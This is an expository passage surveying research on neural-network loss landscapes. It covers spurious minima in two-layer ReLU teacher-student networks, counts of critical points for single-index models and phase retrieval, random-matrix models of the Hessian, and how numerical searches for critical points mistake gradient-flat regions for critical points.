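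Simsek and colleagues (2021) derived general formulas that also count global minima with surplus units whose outputs cancel. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, they show that the critical subspaces inherited from smaller networks outnumber the subspaces of global minima when a network is only slightly wider than necessary, but are outnumbered by them when it is much wider. They also prove that one extra unit is enough to join the separate copies of the global minimum into a single connected set. Counts like these do not give the probability that descent reaches either kind.

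### Training a student to copy a teacher

The constructions so far use data chosen to be difficult. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a task that seems as favourable as possible. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Both networks add up the outputs of ReLU units, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the whole Gaussian distribution of inputs rather than a finite training set. A student with as many units as the teacher can reach zero loss by copying it.

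Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for every equal width from 6 to 20. They first ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped at a positive loss. Suppose that at this point the gradient has length at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B nearby. At distance t in any direction, the loss is then higher than at the starting point by at least

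t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε).

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some small t. The loss is then lower at the starting point than anywhere on a sphere around it, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. A computer checked the inequalities with guaranteed precision and showed that each minimum lies within two millionths of the computed point. By a similar argument, nearly all teachers with random weights have such minima if the number of inputs is large, because random vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular.

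These minima are also easy to fall into. Safran and Shamir made 1,000 runs for each pair of widths, and the share that ended in a spurious minimum rose quickly with size:

| Teacher units | Student of equal width | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, and no more than 20 in total, they found none.

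At the minimum for six units, five student units have each nearly copied a different teacher unit, with a weight of 0.99 in its direction. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 in that teacher unit's direction. The other five compensate with a weight of 0.31 each in the same direction, which brings the total to −0.60 + 5 × 0.31 = 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, each unit's output has a linear part, z/2, and nearly matching the teacher's total corrects most of the linear part of the error. As a result, turning the sixth unit slightly towards the remaining teacher unit would not reduce the error.

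Whether these minima are bad depends on what they are compared with. For 20 units, their average loss is 0.033, while the global minimum is exactly zero. But a student that always gave the teacher's average output would have a loss of 3.41, and the best linear function would have a loss of 0.91. Students trapped at these minima therefore reproduce about 99 per cent of the variance in the teacher's output, which would be good enough for many purposes.

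The spin-glass derivation predicts no spurious minima for a network with one hidden layer, so it accounts for neither the spurious minima that do occur nor the benefit of extra units.

### Families of minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out how the minima in this task are organised. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on the overlaps (scaled inner products) between the weight vectors of student and teacher units and among those of the student units. Huang and colleagues derived exact equations, which do not involve the number of inputs, for how these overlaps change during training. The minima are the values at which the overlaps stop changing and to which they return after a small disturbance.

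In simulations, the final losses clustered tightly around a few separate values. Each value corresponds to a particular number of anti-aligned units, which point away from the teacher unit they should copy, as the sixth unit did above. If all the anti-aligned units are assumed to share one pattern of overlaps and all the aligned units another, the conditions for a minimum at equal width reduce to 11 equations, whose solutions match the simulated loss levels.

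Huang and colleagues followed 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 units. Zero anti-aligned units means the global minimum.

| Anti-aligned units | Ways to choose them | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 17 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 136 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 680 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
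| 4 | 2,380 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The second column gives the number of ways to choose which teacher units the student gets wrong. If each choice corresponds to one minimum, up to reordering the student's units, the first two data columns show how much more often descent reaches each of the better minima. At equal width, a run is 8 times as likely to reach the global minimum as any particular minimum with one anti-aligned unit. The ratio is about 61 for two anti-aligned units and 4,100 for four. Weighting all minima equally would put nearly all the weight on those with many anti-aligned units, each of which descent rarely reaches.

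One extra unit removes the minima with a single anti-aligned unit. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of that kind, and none of their runs ended in one. Minima with two or more anti-aligned units still exist, but they are new arrangements in which the extra unit takes part, rather than old minima with an idle unit added. When Huang and colleagues added an idle unit to an old minimum and disturbed the weights slightly, the student moved away, whereas at equal width it returned. The rows for 18 student units add up to only 81 per cent, so the remaining runs ended in states outside the table, and Huang and colleagues show examples with five and six anti-aligned units.

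*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding two units turns several infinite families of symmetric minima into saddles without creating new spurious minima. For one family, a single unit is enough. Huang and colleagues still found 0.36 per cent of runs trapped with two extra units, which suggests that the result does not cover every minimum that descent can reach.

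The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. Huang and colleagues also report a second set of 10,000 runs for plain gradient descent, used to compare training methods, in which 13.25, 64.18 and 77.50 per cent reached the global minimum at widths 17, 18 and 19. The figure for width 19 is far below the 99.63 per cent in the first set. At that width, training the output weights as well gave 99.48 per cent, and Safran and Shamir found no trapped runs, so the lower figure may be due to unfinished runs. Huang and colleagues also write that nearly all runs reach zero loss with one extra unit, but neither set supports this.

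### What separate loss levels mean for the argument

At equal width, the minima for this task are not all equivalent. Minima with the same number of anti-aligned units have exactly the same loss, but different numbers give different losses, and the starting point determines which level a run reaches. None of Safran and Shamir's runs ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, which leaves a clear gap at the bottom. In the spherical spin glass, by contrast, the final energies cluster more tightly around one value as the dimension grows.

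The levels could conceivably merge into a narrow band in much larger networks. If the number of anti-aligned units grew in proportion to the width and varied little from run to run, final losses would agree closely even though the minima had many different levels. These experiments stop at about 20 units, which is too few to tell.

With two extra units, nearly all runs reach the global minimum, at least in the first set, so their final losses mostly agree even though the remaining local minima have different losses. This is a competing explanation of why large networks are insensitive to their starting point, and it does not require all minima to be nearly as good as the best. The evidence comes from student networks that have more units than a noiseless teacher and an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs. In practice, the data are finite, and nobody knows how many units the task needs.

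## Counting critical points when the randomness comes from data

A spin glass has random coefficients but no data. Another approach is to keep a real training loss, draw the examples at random, and count the resulting critical points. Whether this loss has spurious minima depends largely on the ratio of examples to weights, which has no effect in the spin-glass derivation.

### Why a training loss is not a Gaussian field

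The simplest loss of this kind has a single vector of weights θ in d dimensions:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ·θ, xᵢ·θ*), with i running from 1 to n.

The n inputs xᵢ have independent standard normal entries. A hidden vector θ*, the signal, determines the correct answers, and ℓ measures the error on one example. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the correct answer depends on the input only through one number, xᵢ·θ*. Fitting the model amounts to training one neuron to reproduce the output of another.

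For any fixed θ, xᵢ·θ is Gaussian, but the error on an example is not, because ℓ is a nonlinear function of xᵢ·θ. Averaging over many examples makes R(θ) nearly Gaussian, but only close to its mean. Spurious minima lie far below the mean, and the Kac–Rice formula multiplies the tiny probability of such values by an exponentially large volume, so errors in approximating the tail affect the count. For example, if the loss is the average of 1,000 squared standard normal numbers, its mean is 1 and, to leading order, it falls below one half with probability 10⁻⁴². A Gaussian with the same mean and variance falls below one half with probability 10⁻²⁷, which would make a count 10¹⁵ times too large.

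The gradient and the Hessian cause further trouble. In a Gaussian field they are independent at any given point, and the Hessian's eigenvalues always form a semicircle. Here both are sums over the same examples:

gradient = (1/n) Σ ℓ′ᵢ xᵢ, Hessian = (1/n) Σ ℓ″ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to xᵢ·θ. The gradient and the Hessian therefore depend on each other, and the eigenvalue distribution changes shape from one place to another. In their review of 2022, Ros and Fyodorov still listed non-Gaussian landscapes as an outstanding challenge.

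### Fixing the outputs first

Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, found a way to do the calculation for single-index models. For each input xᵢ, the model's output is yᵢ = xᵢ·θ and the signal's output is yᵢ* = xᵢ·θ*. Once these 2n numbers are fixed, so are all the ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ, but the d − 2 components of each input perpendicular to θ and θ* still form an independent Gaussian vector. In those directions, the gradient is a sum of Gaussian vectors with fixed weights, so it is Gaussian too. The Hessian becomes a standard type of random matrix whose eigenvalues depend only on how the ℓ″ᵢ are distributed.

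It remains to add up the contributions of all possible sets of outputs. Let ν be the joint distribution of y and y*, let q = θ·θ* be the overlap with the signal, and let α = n/d be the number of examples per dimension. With θ and θ* on the unit sphere, the complexity of critical points with overlap q and loss e is

Σ(q, e) = ½(1 + ln α) + ½ ln(1 − q²) + max { −½ ln⟨ℓ′²⟩ + ⟨ln|λ|⟩ − αD(ν) }.

The maximum is over all ν that give an average loss of e and a gradient with no component towards the signal. The term with q reflects how much of the sphere has that overlap. The term with ℓ′ comes from the probability density of a zero gradient, and the average of ln|λ| over the Hessian's eigenvalues comes from the determinant in the Kac–Rice formula. The relative entropy D(ν) measures how far ν is from the Gaussian distribution of outputs at an arbitrary point with that overlap. The probability that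 n examples follow ν is about exp(−nD), so any given departure from the Gaussian becomes exponentially less likely as n grows.

Maillard and colleagues proved a formula of this kind for average counts, assuming that the Hessian very rarely has eigenvalues close to zero. They also used the replica method, a physics technique that lacks a general proof, to derive a second, longer formula for typical counts.

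Their calculation requires α > 1. With fewer examples than dimensions, some weight vectors are perpendicular to every input, and critical points can form continuous sets, which cannot be counted. The calculation therefore excludes the case that matters most for the argument about networks, where there are more weights than examples.

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, removed the assumption about the Hessian by treating the outputs as extra unknowns. They replaced the d equations that set the gradient to zero with a larger system in both the weights and the outputs, whose solutions correspond to the critical points. Each equation is linear in the inputs, so the system is Gaussian even though the loss is not.

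Asgari and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the average number of minima, but an exponentially small bound is enough to rule minima out. To test whether the bound was exponentially too large, they applied it to strictly convex losses, which have at most one minimum. The bound's growth rate was zero for the properties of the true minimum and negative for all others.

### Enough data can leave one kind of minimum

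Earlier general results guaranteed a simple landscape only if the number of examples grew at least as fast as d log d, where d is the dimension. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, prove that for many single-index losses a constant number of examples per dimension is enough. Above that constant, all minima within a large region have practically the same training loss and the same distance from the signal. They expect that there is then only one minimum, but have not proved it.

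The main example is linear regression with Tukey's loss, which rises with the error up to a cutoff and is flat beyond it, limiting the influence of outliers. The flat part makes the loss non-convex. In one setting, the cutoff was 1, and the noise was about ±0.35 for 98 per cent of examples and ±3.5 for the rest. Partly heuristic calculations put the change at α ≈ 5 for this noise.

Montanari and Saeed tested this by running gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets, with d = 200 and various amounts of noise. Above the predicted threshold, the runs on a given data set ended at the same weights, and below it they ended far apart. The proof is much less sharp than the experiment, because the condition in their theorem for regression cannot hold below about 90 examples per dimension.

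Here the landscape clearly explains why the starting point does not matter, but the explanation is the opposite of the spin-glass one. The runs agree because the data have eliminated other minima near the signal. Minima with a much higher loss may still exist far from the signal, where Tukey's loss is flat, so the result also depends on starting in a reasonable region.

### Three counts for phase retrieval

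Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, simplified the formulas enough to evaluate them on a laptop, and applied them to phase retrieval. This is the problem of recovering a signal from the sizes of its measurements alone, as when a detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. With real numbers, the missing information is just a sign. The loss is

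ℓ(y, y*) = (y² − y*²)²/(a + y*²),

with a = 0.01 unless stated otherwise. It is zero at θ* and −θ*, and both count as success.

A random starting point has an overlap q of about 1/√d with the signal, so in high dimension descent starts very close to the equator, where q = 0.

Maillard and colleagues count all critical points, then those of low index (an index fraction that tends to zero), and finally minima. For minima they have only an upper bound, because the calculation uses the overall distribution of the Hessian's d eigenvalues. A few negative eigenvalues don't change that distribution, so the count can include saddles with a few descending directions. They tighten the bound by excluding any point where the loss curves downwards in the direction of the signal, a condition that depends only on ν.

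Without this condition, the method would never show that the minima disappear. With unlimited data, the loss would depend only on q and would be the same for q and −q, so the gradient would be zero everywhere on the equator. A finite data set adds random bumps that break this flat ring into exponentially many critical points, however small the bumps are. So on the equator, neither the count of all critical points nor the count of low-index ones reaches zero complexity at any finite α, while the bound on minima does at α ≈ 7.49. Away from the equator, even the count of all critical points can reach zero complexity, as it does at α ≈ 4.55 for an overlap of 0.4.

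When α is below 7.49, the predicted minima on the equator occupy a band of losses that narrows as α grows. For a = 1 and α = 3, a typical minimum has a training loss of about 0.096, compared with an average of 1.93 at a random point. Its outputs on the training data are close in size to the correct ones, but its overlap with the signal is zero, so its expected loss on new inputs is 1.93, the same as at a random point. The ReLU student networks, by contrast, closely matched their teacher even at spurious minima. With only three examples per dimension, a low training loss is much weaker evidence of good performance on new inputs.

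These formulas are not fully rigorous. Maillard and colleagues start from essentially proven results, but simplify them with the level of rigor usual in theoretical physics, and do not prove that the resulting equations have a unique solution. They found two solutions in a small range when counting all critical points, but never when counting minima or low-index saddles. The counts are also averages, so a positive complexity only suggests that minima exist.

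### How a minimum becomes unstable towards the signal

Adding data can turn a minimum into a saddle with a single descending direction. In a simple model of this, the Hessian at the minimum is a large random matrix whose eigenvalues form a semicircle from 0 to 4. Such a minimum is barely stable, as Maillard and colleagues found typical minima to be. The signal reduces the curvature by s in its own direction and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged. More data correspond to a larger s, because the random fluctuations average out but the signal's effect remains.

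The lowest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the semicircle up to s = 1. For s > 1, it separates from the others and moves to 2 − s − 1/s. The squared overlap of its eigenvector with the signal is then 1 − 1/s².

| Strength s | Lowest eigenvalue | Squared overlap of its direction with the signal | Curvature straight towards the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.8 |
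| 1.5 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.90 | 0.84 | −0.5 |

At s = 1.5 the point is already a saddle, although the loss still curves upwards in the direction of the signal. The loss curves downwards along only one direction, which mixes the signal with other directions, and all the other eigenvalues remain at zero or above. Escaping the saddle along this direction increases the overlap with the signal.

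Mathematicians call the separation of this eigenvalue a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization*, calculated when it happens during gradient descent in phase retrieval, using the joint distribution of true and predicted outputs at each moment. Maillard and colleagues extended the calculation to any overlap and applied it to the output distributions from their count of minima. On the equator they find:

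| Examples per dimension α | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | The highest minima become unstable towards the signal |
| 4.39 | The lowest minima become unstable too |
| About 7.0 | The bound on minima falls below the count of low-index saddles |
| 7.49 | The bound rules out all minima on the equator |

The most numerous minima become unstable at a value between 2.76 and 4.39. (One sentence in the appendix, about a = 1, reverses the order of high and low minima, which conflicts with the rest of the article.)

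For α between 4.39 and 7.49, the bound is still exponential, but the points it covers all have a descending direction, so none are minima. At α = 6.5, the bound has a complexity of about 0.007, so its leading term gives about 10³⁰ points for d = 10,000 but only 36 for d = 512.

### The test against gradient descent

Maillard and colleagues compared these predictions with gradient descent in 512 dimensions. They ran it 1,000 to 2,400 times for each setting, each time with new data and a new starting point, and counted a run as successful if the absolute value of its final overlap with the signal exceeded 0.99.

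Maillard and colleagues had to modify the descent to make the comparison fair. Early in a run, the Hessian can have a descending direction towards the signal that later disappears. In infinite dimension, the initial overlap with the signal is too small to benefit from this direction. In 512 dimensions, the overlap starts at about 0.04 and grows exponentially, so it can become large before the direction disappears. Larger simulations would hardly help, because growing from 1/√d to 1 takes only about 2.2 times as long in a million dimensions as in 512. They therefore held the overlap at its starting value for up to 60,000 steps while the other directions settled, then let the weights move freely.

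This change raised the success threshold to a considerably larger α. Ordinary gradient descent at this size therefore needs less data than the infinite-dimensional theory suggests, because of an effect that no count of critical points includes.

Where runs failed, the minima they reached closely matched the predictions. For overlaps near 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the average loss of these minima lay within the predicted band and near the value at which minima are most numerous. On the equator, at α = 3.5 and 4.5, the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues agreed with the theory even in the tails. The joint distribution of true and predicted outputs, which is far from Gaussian, also agreed. The distribution of the second derivatives ℓ″ matched except for a sharp feature at zero that the simulations did not resolve.

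In phase retrieval, descent seems to end at the kind of minimum that the count shows is most common, although nobody has worked out how many starting points lead to each one. This was not guaranteed, since descent in the ReLU student networks reached the better minima disproportionately often.

Success rates on the equator also agreed with the theory for a = 0.01. The runs began to succeed at about the α where typical minima become unstable. Bonnaire and colleagues had earlier estimated the transition at about 4.0 from simulations of different sizes. All these values are well below 7.49, so descent finds the signal at values of α where the upper bound on the number of minima is still exponential.

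Much of that gap exists because the bound includes saddles. But the theory also has a narrower range, from the threshold for typical minima up to 4.39, where descent can succeed even though exponentially many of the lowest minima are still stable. Descent stops short of these minima, as it also does in the spherical spin glass, and here a saddle higher up leads to the signal. The outcome depends on which points descent meets and whether it can escape them, which we can't tell from the total number of minima.

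The agreement was poorer elsewhere. For a = 1, the theory predicts a threshold of 5.94, but the simulations went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding between 4.15 and 5.20. This rise was gradual, which makes any single threshold doubtful. A more careful analysis by Bonnaire and colleagues gave 5.55. For runs that started with some overlap, descent succeeded with clearly less data than predicted. This is partly because failing runs initially drift to a larger overlap than they started with, but correcting for this did not eliminate the discrepancy. Maillard and colleagues suspect that 512 dimensions are too few, and that calculating typical instead of average counts would lower the predicted threshold.

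### Towards networks

Both the regression and the phase-retrieval results concern a single neuron. The theorem of Asgari and colleagues also covers a network with several hidden units and fixed output weights, as long as the number of units stays constant while the number of inputs and examples grows, but they left the analysis of such a network to later work. The theorem does not cover networks whose hidden layers are about as wide as the input, or networks with several hidden layers.

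The inputs are Gaussian throughout, so the components left over after fixing the outputs are independent of those outputs. Images do not have this property. According to Maillard and colleagues, Tsironis and Moustakas have derived equations for the average number of critical points with more structured data, again for models with a single neuron.

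## Numerical searches for critical points

Nobody has a formula that counts the critical points of a network with several hidden layers trained on real data. One can still look for some of them by computer. Gradient descent is no help, because it moves away from saddles. Most searches use Newton's method instead, which can stop at a critical point of any index. It treats the loss near the current weights as a quadratic function and jumps to that function's critical point:

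w → w − H⁻¹∇L(w)

where H is the Hessian. The function x² − y² is already quadratic, so a single jump from any starting point lands exactly on the saddle. Other functions take several jumps. Close to a critical point with an invertible Hessian, each jump roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

### The search of 2014

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether Bray and Dean's curve of index against energy also holds for neural networks. They used small networks and shrank the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 10 × 10 pixels.

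For MNIST, they first trained a network 20 times from different random seeds, using saddle-free Newton, their own optimiser for escaping saddles. They then ran 200 searches. Half started from the weights of a randomly chosen run at some point in its first 20 passes through the data, with a little random noise added. The other half started from weights drawn uniformly from a unit cube. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 three-layer tanh networks by stochastic gradient descent for 10 to 300 passes and started a search from each.

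In both cases the points Dauphin and colleagues found lay close to a rising curve, with few negative eigenvalues at low loss and many at high loss. They found no minima at high loss. They concluded that the theory of Gaussian fields holds qualitatively for neural networks.

Dauphin and colleagues also plotted the Hessian's eigenvalues at three of the critical points for each data set. The distribution moved towards negative values as the loss rose, as in a Gaussian field, but it had a tall peak at zero instead of the shape of a semicircle. They took the peak as a sign that a plateau surrounds every critical point.

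Later measurements suggest that the peak is a general feature of large networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that the spectrum consists of a bulk near zero and some outliers. The peak makes the index harder to measure, because rounding errors can make a zero eigenvalue appear slightly positive or negative. Researchers must therefore choose how negative an eigenvalue has to be to count, and the index can depend heavily on that choice if most eigenvalues are close to zero.

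A search also needs a stopping rule, since a computed gradient is almost never exactly zero. Dauphin and colleagues do not report how small the gradient had to be for them to accept a point as critical, and this omission turned out to matter a great deal.

### A Hessian made of two random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, looked for a random-matrix model that suits networks better than the semicircle. They started from the structure of the squared error. For m examples and a network with a single output ŷ, the loss is the sum of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² divided by 2m, and its Hessian is exactly

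H = (1/m) Σ ∇ŷᵢ∇ŷᵢᵀ + (1/m) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)∇²ŷᵢ.

The first sum cannot have negative eigenvalues. If there are more weights than examples, many of its eigenvalues are zero. Any downward curvature must come from the second sum, which shrinks as the errors shrink.

Pennington and Bahri replaced the first sum with a Wishart matrix (a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose) and the second with a plain symmetric random matrix whose variance is proportional to the loss. They assumed that the two matrices are independent. This is only an approximation, because in a real network both sums depend on the same weights and examples.

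The model has a critical loss, below which the whole spectrum lies above zero. It depends on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. In suitable units it is

ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2))/16,

which is 0.125 when φ is close to 0, 0.044 at φ = ¼, 0.011 at φ = ½, and 0 at φ = 1. Slightly above the critical loss, the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the height above it.

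Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported the 3/2 power. But this is a weak test of the model, because a Gaussian field has the same exponent, as would any model whose eigenvalue density has a similar edge. The values of the index agreed less well with the model. In one memorisation task, the loss at the minima was close to ½(1 − φ)², a formula that Pennington and Bahri left as an open problem to explain. A linear model fitting random targets of variance 1 would instead leave a loss of about ½(1 − φ).

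The model behaves differently when there are more weights than examples, the case that matters most for the argument about large networks. A fraction 1 − 1/φ of the Wishart matrix's eigenvalues are then zero, and adding even a very small symmetric random matrix makes about half of these zero eigenvalues negative. With twice as many weights as examples, a quarter of all directions would lead downward at a typical critical point barely above zero loss. The index would jump instead of rising gradually, so there is no 3/2 power law. The model still implies that typical critical points with positive loss are saddles.

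*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compares several random-matrix models with the Hessian spectra of real networks at the end of training. It reports good matches for less standard models, such as products of random matrices. A close fit does not show that the network is at a critical point, because a Hessian exists at every setting of the weights.

### A test with known answers

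Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019), in *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, checked the search methods on a network whose critical points Baldi and Hornik had already worked out. It had 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs, all linear. They compared three methods:

- A damped Newton method similar to that of Dauphin and colleagues, which adds a constant to the Hessian's eigenvalues to keep the jumps under control.
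- Newton-MR, a newer variant that chooses the length of each jump so that the gradient shrinks.
- Gradient norm minimisation, the method Pennington and Bahri used, which applies ordinary descent to ½|∇L|² instead of to the loss.

They ran each method 150 times from points along ten training runs and accepted a result if the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. All three methods found critical points with the correct loss and index. Newton-MR was the fastest, with a median of 221 steps against 430 for the damped method. Gradient norm minimisation got stuck in 62.7 per cent of its runs, and its successful runs took about a hundred times as many steps as the Newton methods did.

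The threshold for accepting a point had to be very strict. At 10⁻⁶, the value Pennington and Bahri used, many accepted points had the wrong loss or index. No single threshold is safe for every function, as the certificate that Safran and Shamir used for their spurious minima shows. The largest gradient it allows depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and approaches zero as that eigenvalue does.

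Frye and colleagues then skipped the search and plotted loss against index for the starting points, which were ordinary points along the training runs. They got the same upward-bending curve as the earlier studies. The true critical points of this network, however, lie almost on a straight line, according to the exact formula for the index. If the loss is the sum of the discarded λ's, the index never differs by more than 6 from the height above the minimum, on a scale from 0 to 64. A curve of the expected shape is therefore very poor evidence that a search has found critical points.

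Even the genuine critical points were a biased sample, because all the methods favoured those with low loss, which keep the principal directions with the most variation. Frye and colleagues measured this bias by the entropy of the directions kept, which would be 4 bits if all 16 directions were equally common.

| How Newton-MR's starting points were chosen | Without noise | With moderate noise |
|---|---|---|
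| Evenly over the passes of a training run, similar to Dauphin and colleagues | 2.22 bits | 2.50 bits |
| Evenly over the height of the loss, as Pennington and Bahri did | 3.05 bits | 3.34 bits |

Stronger noise increased the bias towards low loss. Bray and Dean had suspected a similar bias in searches on glass-forming liquids. The bias matters less when studying only the region that training passes through, but a curve for all critical points needs an even sample of them.

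### Why a search can stop in the wrong place

Frye's thesis reports that the first attempts to reproduce the 2014 and 2017 results on nonlinear networks seemed to fail because the gradient did not shrink far enough. Frye suspected mistakes in the code and its settings, and found some by using the linear network as a check. Even after the code worked on the linear network, it still failed on nonlinear ones.

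Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, traced much of the trouble to the search methods. Gradient norm minimisation follows the slope of ½|∇L|², which is H∇L. This vector is zero at a critical point, where ∇L = 0, but also wherever the Hessian H maps a non-zero gradient to zero, which the researchers call a gradient-flat point. The loss still slopes there, but to first order the slope does not change along the direction of the gradient, so the second derivatives don't show where the slope might reach zero. Newton's method has the same weakness, because no step p satisfies its equation Hp = −∇L at such a point.

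Their example is a function of two variables:

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

The derivative with respect to y is 3.6y³ + 10y, which is zero only at y = 0. The derivative with respect to x is

x³ − 6x + 9 = (x + 3)(x² − 3x + 3),

and the second bracket is never zero for real x. The only critical point is therefore (−3, 0), which is the global minimum. The second derivative with respect to x is 3x² − 6, which vanishes at x = √2 and x = −√2. At y = 0 the gradient points along x, so both of these places are gradient-flat.

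| Point | Slope along x | Curvature along x | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 21 | 6.25 |
| (−√2, 0) | 14.7 | 0 | 22.3 |
| (√2, 0) | 3.3 | 0 | 47.7 |

Between −√2 and √2 the slope along x is positive but gets smaller as x increases. A method that reduces the size of the gradient therefore moves right, uphill and away from the minimum. Beyond √2 the slope gets larger again, so the method settles at √2, where the slope is smaller than at any nearby point. The slope is positive everywhere to the right of −3, so ordinary gradient descent passes √2 and continues to the minimum.

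Newton's method without safeguards behaves erratically here. Starting from x = 2, y = 0, it goes to x = 1.17, then 3.04, 2.17 and 1.41. At 1.41 the curvature is almost zero, and the next jump takes it to about 73. Practical versions control the length of the jumps by requiring the gradient to shrink, which prevents most of this behaviour but lets the search settle at the false target. Some of Frye and colleagues' Newton-MR runs on this function settled there, while others made a lucky long jump and reached the real minimum. In the failed runs, the squared length of the gradient levelled off near 10, typically several orders of magnitude below its starting value, so it would have looked like zero on an ordinary graph.

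Chemists already knew about this weakness. McIver and Komornicki proposed minimising the gradient norm in 1972 to find the transition states of chemical reactions, and a critique followed in 1981. Two groups reinvented the method in 2000, and in 2002 Doye and Wales showed that on some surfaces most of the points it finds are not critical points. Pennington and Bahri later came up with the method independently for neural networks.

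### The search repeated on nonlinear networks

Frye and colleagues tested how common the problem is on a nonlinear autoencoder trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The network had 552 parameters and hidden layers of 8 and 16 units, which used Swish, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The researchers ran Newton-MR 100 times from points on training runs, for up to 500 steps each time.

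They measured flatness by how far the computed jump p was from solving Newton's equation:

r = |Hp + ∇L| / (‖H‖·|p| + |∇L|)

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the Hessian's entries. If p solves the equation exactly, r is 0. If the Hessian maps the whole gradient to zero, the best available jump is no jump at all, and r is 1. They called a final point gradient-flat if r was above 0.9 and the gradient was too large for a critical point.

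| Where the run ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Likely critical point (squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| Gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

Far more runs encountered a flat region than ended in one. In 89 of the 100 runs, r rose above 0.9 at some step, and in 99 runs at least half of the gradient lay in directions that the Hessian maps to zero. One run stopped in a flat region with a squared gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, smaller than any value Frye and colleagues had seen while training the network. A search that accepted any point with a gradient much smaller than those seen in training would have wrongly counted this one as critical.

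Frye and colleagues then took the flattest point of each run and plotted loss against index for those with a reasonably small gradient. Most of the plotted points were not critical, yet the plot looked very much like the 2014 curve. It bent upwards, had little spread at low index, and contained no minima or near-minima at high loss.

The likely critical points did not follow the curve, on which points with such a high loss have a high index. All of them had a low index, though their loss was about the same as that of a network with all its weights at zero. This is less surprising given that a deep linear network has a high-loss saddle of index 0 where all its weights are zero. The points from the search are not evidence of bad local minima, because their index was not zero.

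A classifier with hidden layers of 12 and 8 units gave similar results. About 90 per cent of its 60 runs passed through a gradient-flat region, although fewer ended in one. The final points formed the same curve as before.

The third network had 1,160 weights and 50 training images of handwritten zeros and ones, with the labels shuffled. After normal training, it matched the shuffled labels for at least 48 of the 50 images. But one search found a critical point with index 0 and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, the loss of a network that assigns both labels equal probability for every input. Frye and colleagues describe this point as a bad local minimum.

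The explanation is probably that weight decay created a local minimum at zero weights. The network had two hidden layers and no biases, so, as with the loss ½(abc − 1)², the data contribute nothing to the gradient or the Hessian there. The weight decay that Frye and colleagues used adds positive curvature in every direction, and the loss at this point is exactly ln 2. If the weight decay is weak, only descent that starts very close to zero would end there. The result refutes the strict claim that such networks have no bad minima, but it gives no reason to think that training from ordinary random weights is likely to reach one.

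### What the failed searches change

These experiments remove most of the numerical support for the claim about critical points. Frye writes that the well-known results of 2014 and 2017 "need an asterisk", because the points they describe appear to be gradient-flat rather than critical.

The case is stronger against the 2017 study, whose threshold of 10⁻⁶ for the squared gradient falls in the middle of the range that Frye and colleagues observed at false targets. The case against the 2014 study is more circumstantial because its description omits details needed to repeat the search exactly. Frye and colleagues point to another graph in the same article, in which saddle-free Newton seems to stop with a gradient of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. If the searches stopped at similar values, they did not reach critical points. A similar damped Newton method also did badly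 in Frye and colleagues' own tests.

The claim could still be true, because a search that fails to find critical points cannot show that they differ from those of a Gaussian field. As Frye and colleagues acknowledge, there may also be bad minima that training avoids. They studied very small networks, so the figures of 14 and 28 per cent may not apply to larger ones. They expect flatness to be more common in large networks, because the share of zero eigenvalues in the Hessian tends to grow with the number of weights.

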